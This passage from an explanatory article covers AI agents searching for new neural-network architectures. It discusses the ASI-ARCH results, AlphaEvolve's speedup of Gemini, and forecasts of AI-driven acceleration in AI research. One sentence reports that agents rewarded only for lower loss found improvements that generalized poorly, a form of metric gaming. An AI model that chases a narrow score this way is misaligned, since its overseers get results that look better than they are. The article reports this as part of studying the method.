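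The researchers gave every design the same total training compute, so a design that needed more arithmetic per token was trained on less text. They also rejected any design that took 1.2 times as long per training step as the original. After 80 rounds, the best design was Context-First DeltaNet, which adds a second, simpler memory whose contribution does not depend on the current token's query. At 1.3 billion parameters, with the compute needed to train an ordinary Gated DeltaNet on 100 billion tokens, the new layer beat Gated DeltaNet-2 on language modeling, common-sense questions and finding information in text.

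When Liu and colleagues removed the variety of backgrounds, the agents stopped making progress early. When they rewarded only lower loss, the agents found improvements that carried over less well to other tests. These results suggest that a better-organized search can escape some dead ends. But the agents could change only the fixed-memory layer, not the depth, width or MLP layers, so the experiment could have produced a better part for a hybrid but not a new way of learning.

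Google has already used automated search in a leading model, with a smaller effect. According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made one part of Gemini's computation 23% faster, which cut training time by only about 1% because that part accounted for little of the total work.

### Could AI research speed up as mathematics did?

Patel thinks AI systems will soon advance AI research as they have mathematics, where they have solved hundreds of open problems within months. He argues that AI research suits them even better, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while a lab mainly wants to know whether a recipe trains better models. Persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighboring fields may therefore be enough to find better recipes, and Douglas says inventing the transformer required those same abilities.

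There is already some evidence of a speed-up. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), OpenAI reports that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

OpenAI's Pachocki thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. OpenAI also predicts further "transformative capabilities" once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news's summary of its post. Its best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, it will reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that and 0.68 after about four months, even without an avalanche.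 But Pachocki calls the avalanche only conceivable, and the pretraining advances could as easily be better data or a better optimizer as a new architecture.

The comparison with mathematics is imperfect in one important way, because a computer can check a proof with certainty, but a new architecture that passes a small test still has to pass a larger one. ASI-ARCH's first-stage runs used about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP each, so it would have rejected the design in the invented example whose advantage appears only above 10²² FLOP. The compute MiniMax used to pretrain M2 would be enough for about 14 million of those runs, but only about 2,200 runs the size of the largest ones in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

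AI systems will therefore produce promising designs much faster than labs can test them at full size. They may narrow this gap by learning to predict from small experiments which designs will scale, or by making large runs cheaper. Until they do, automated search will favor designs that show an advantage early and fit into existing models, so gradual change is more likely than a sudden replacement. A design that shows no promise until it gets a huge training run will still need a person, or an AI system with a very large budget, to take the risk of funding it.
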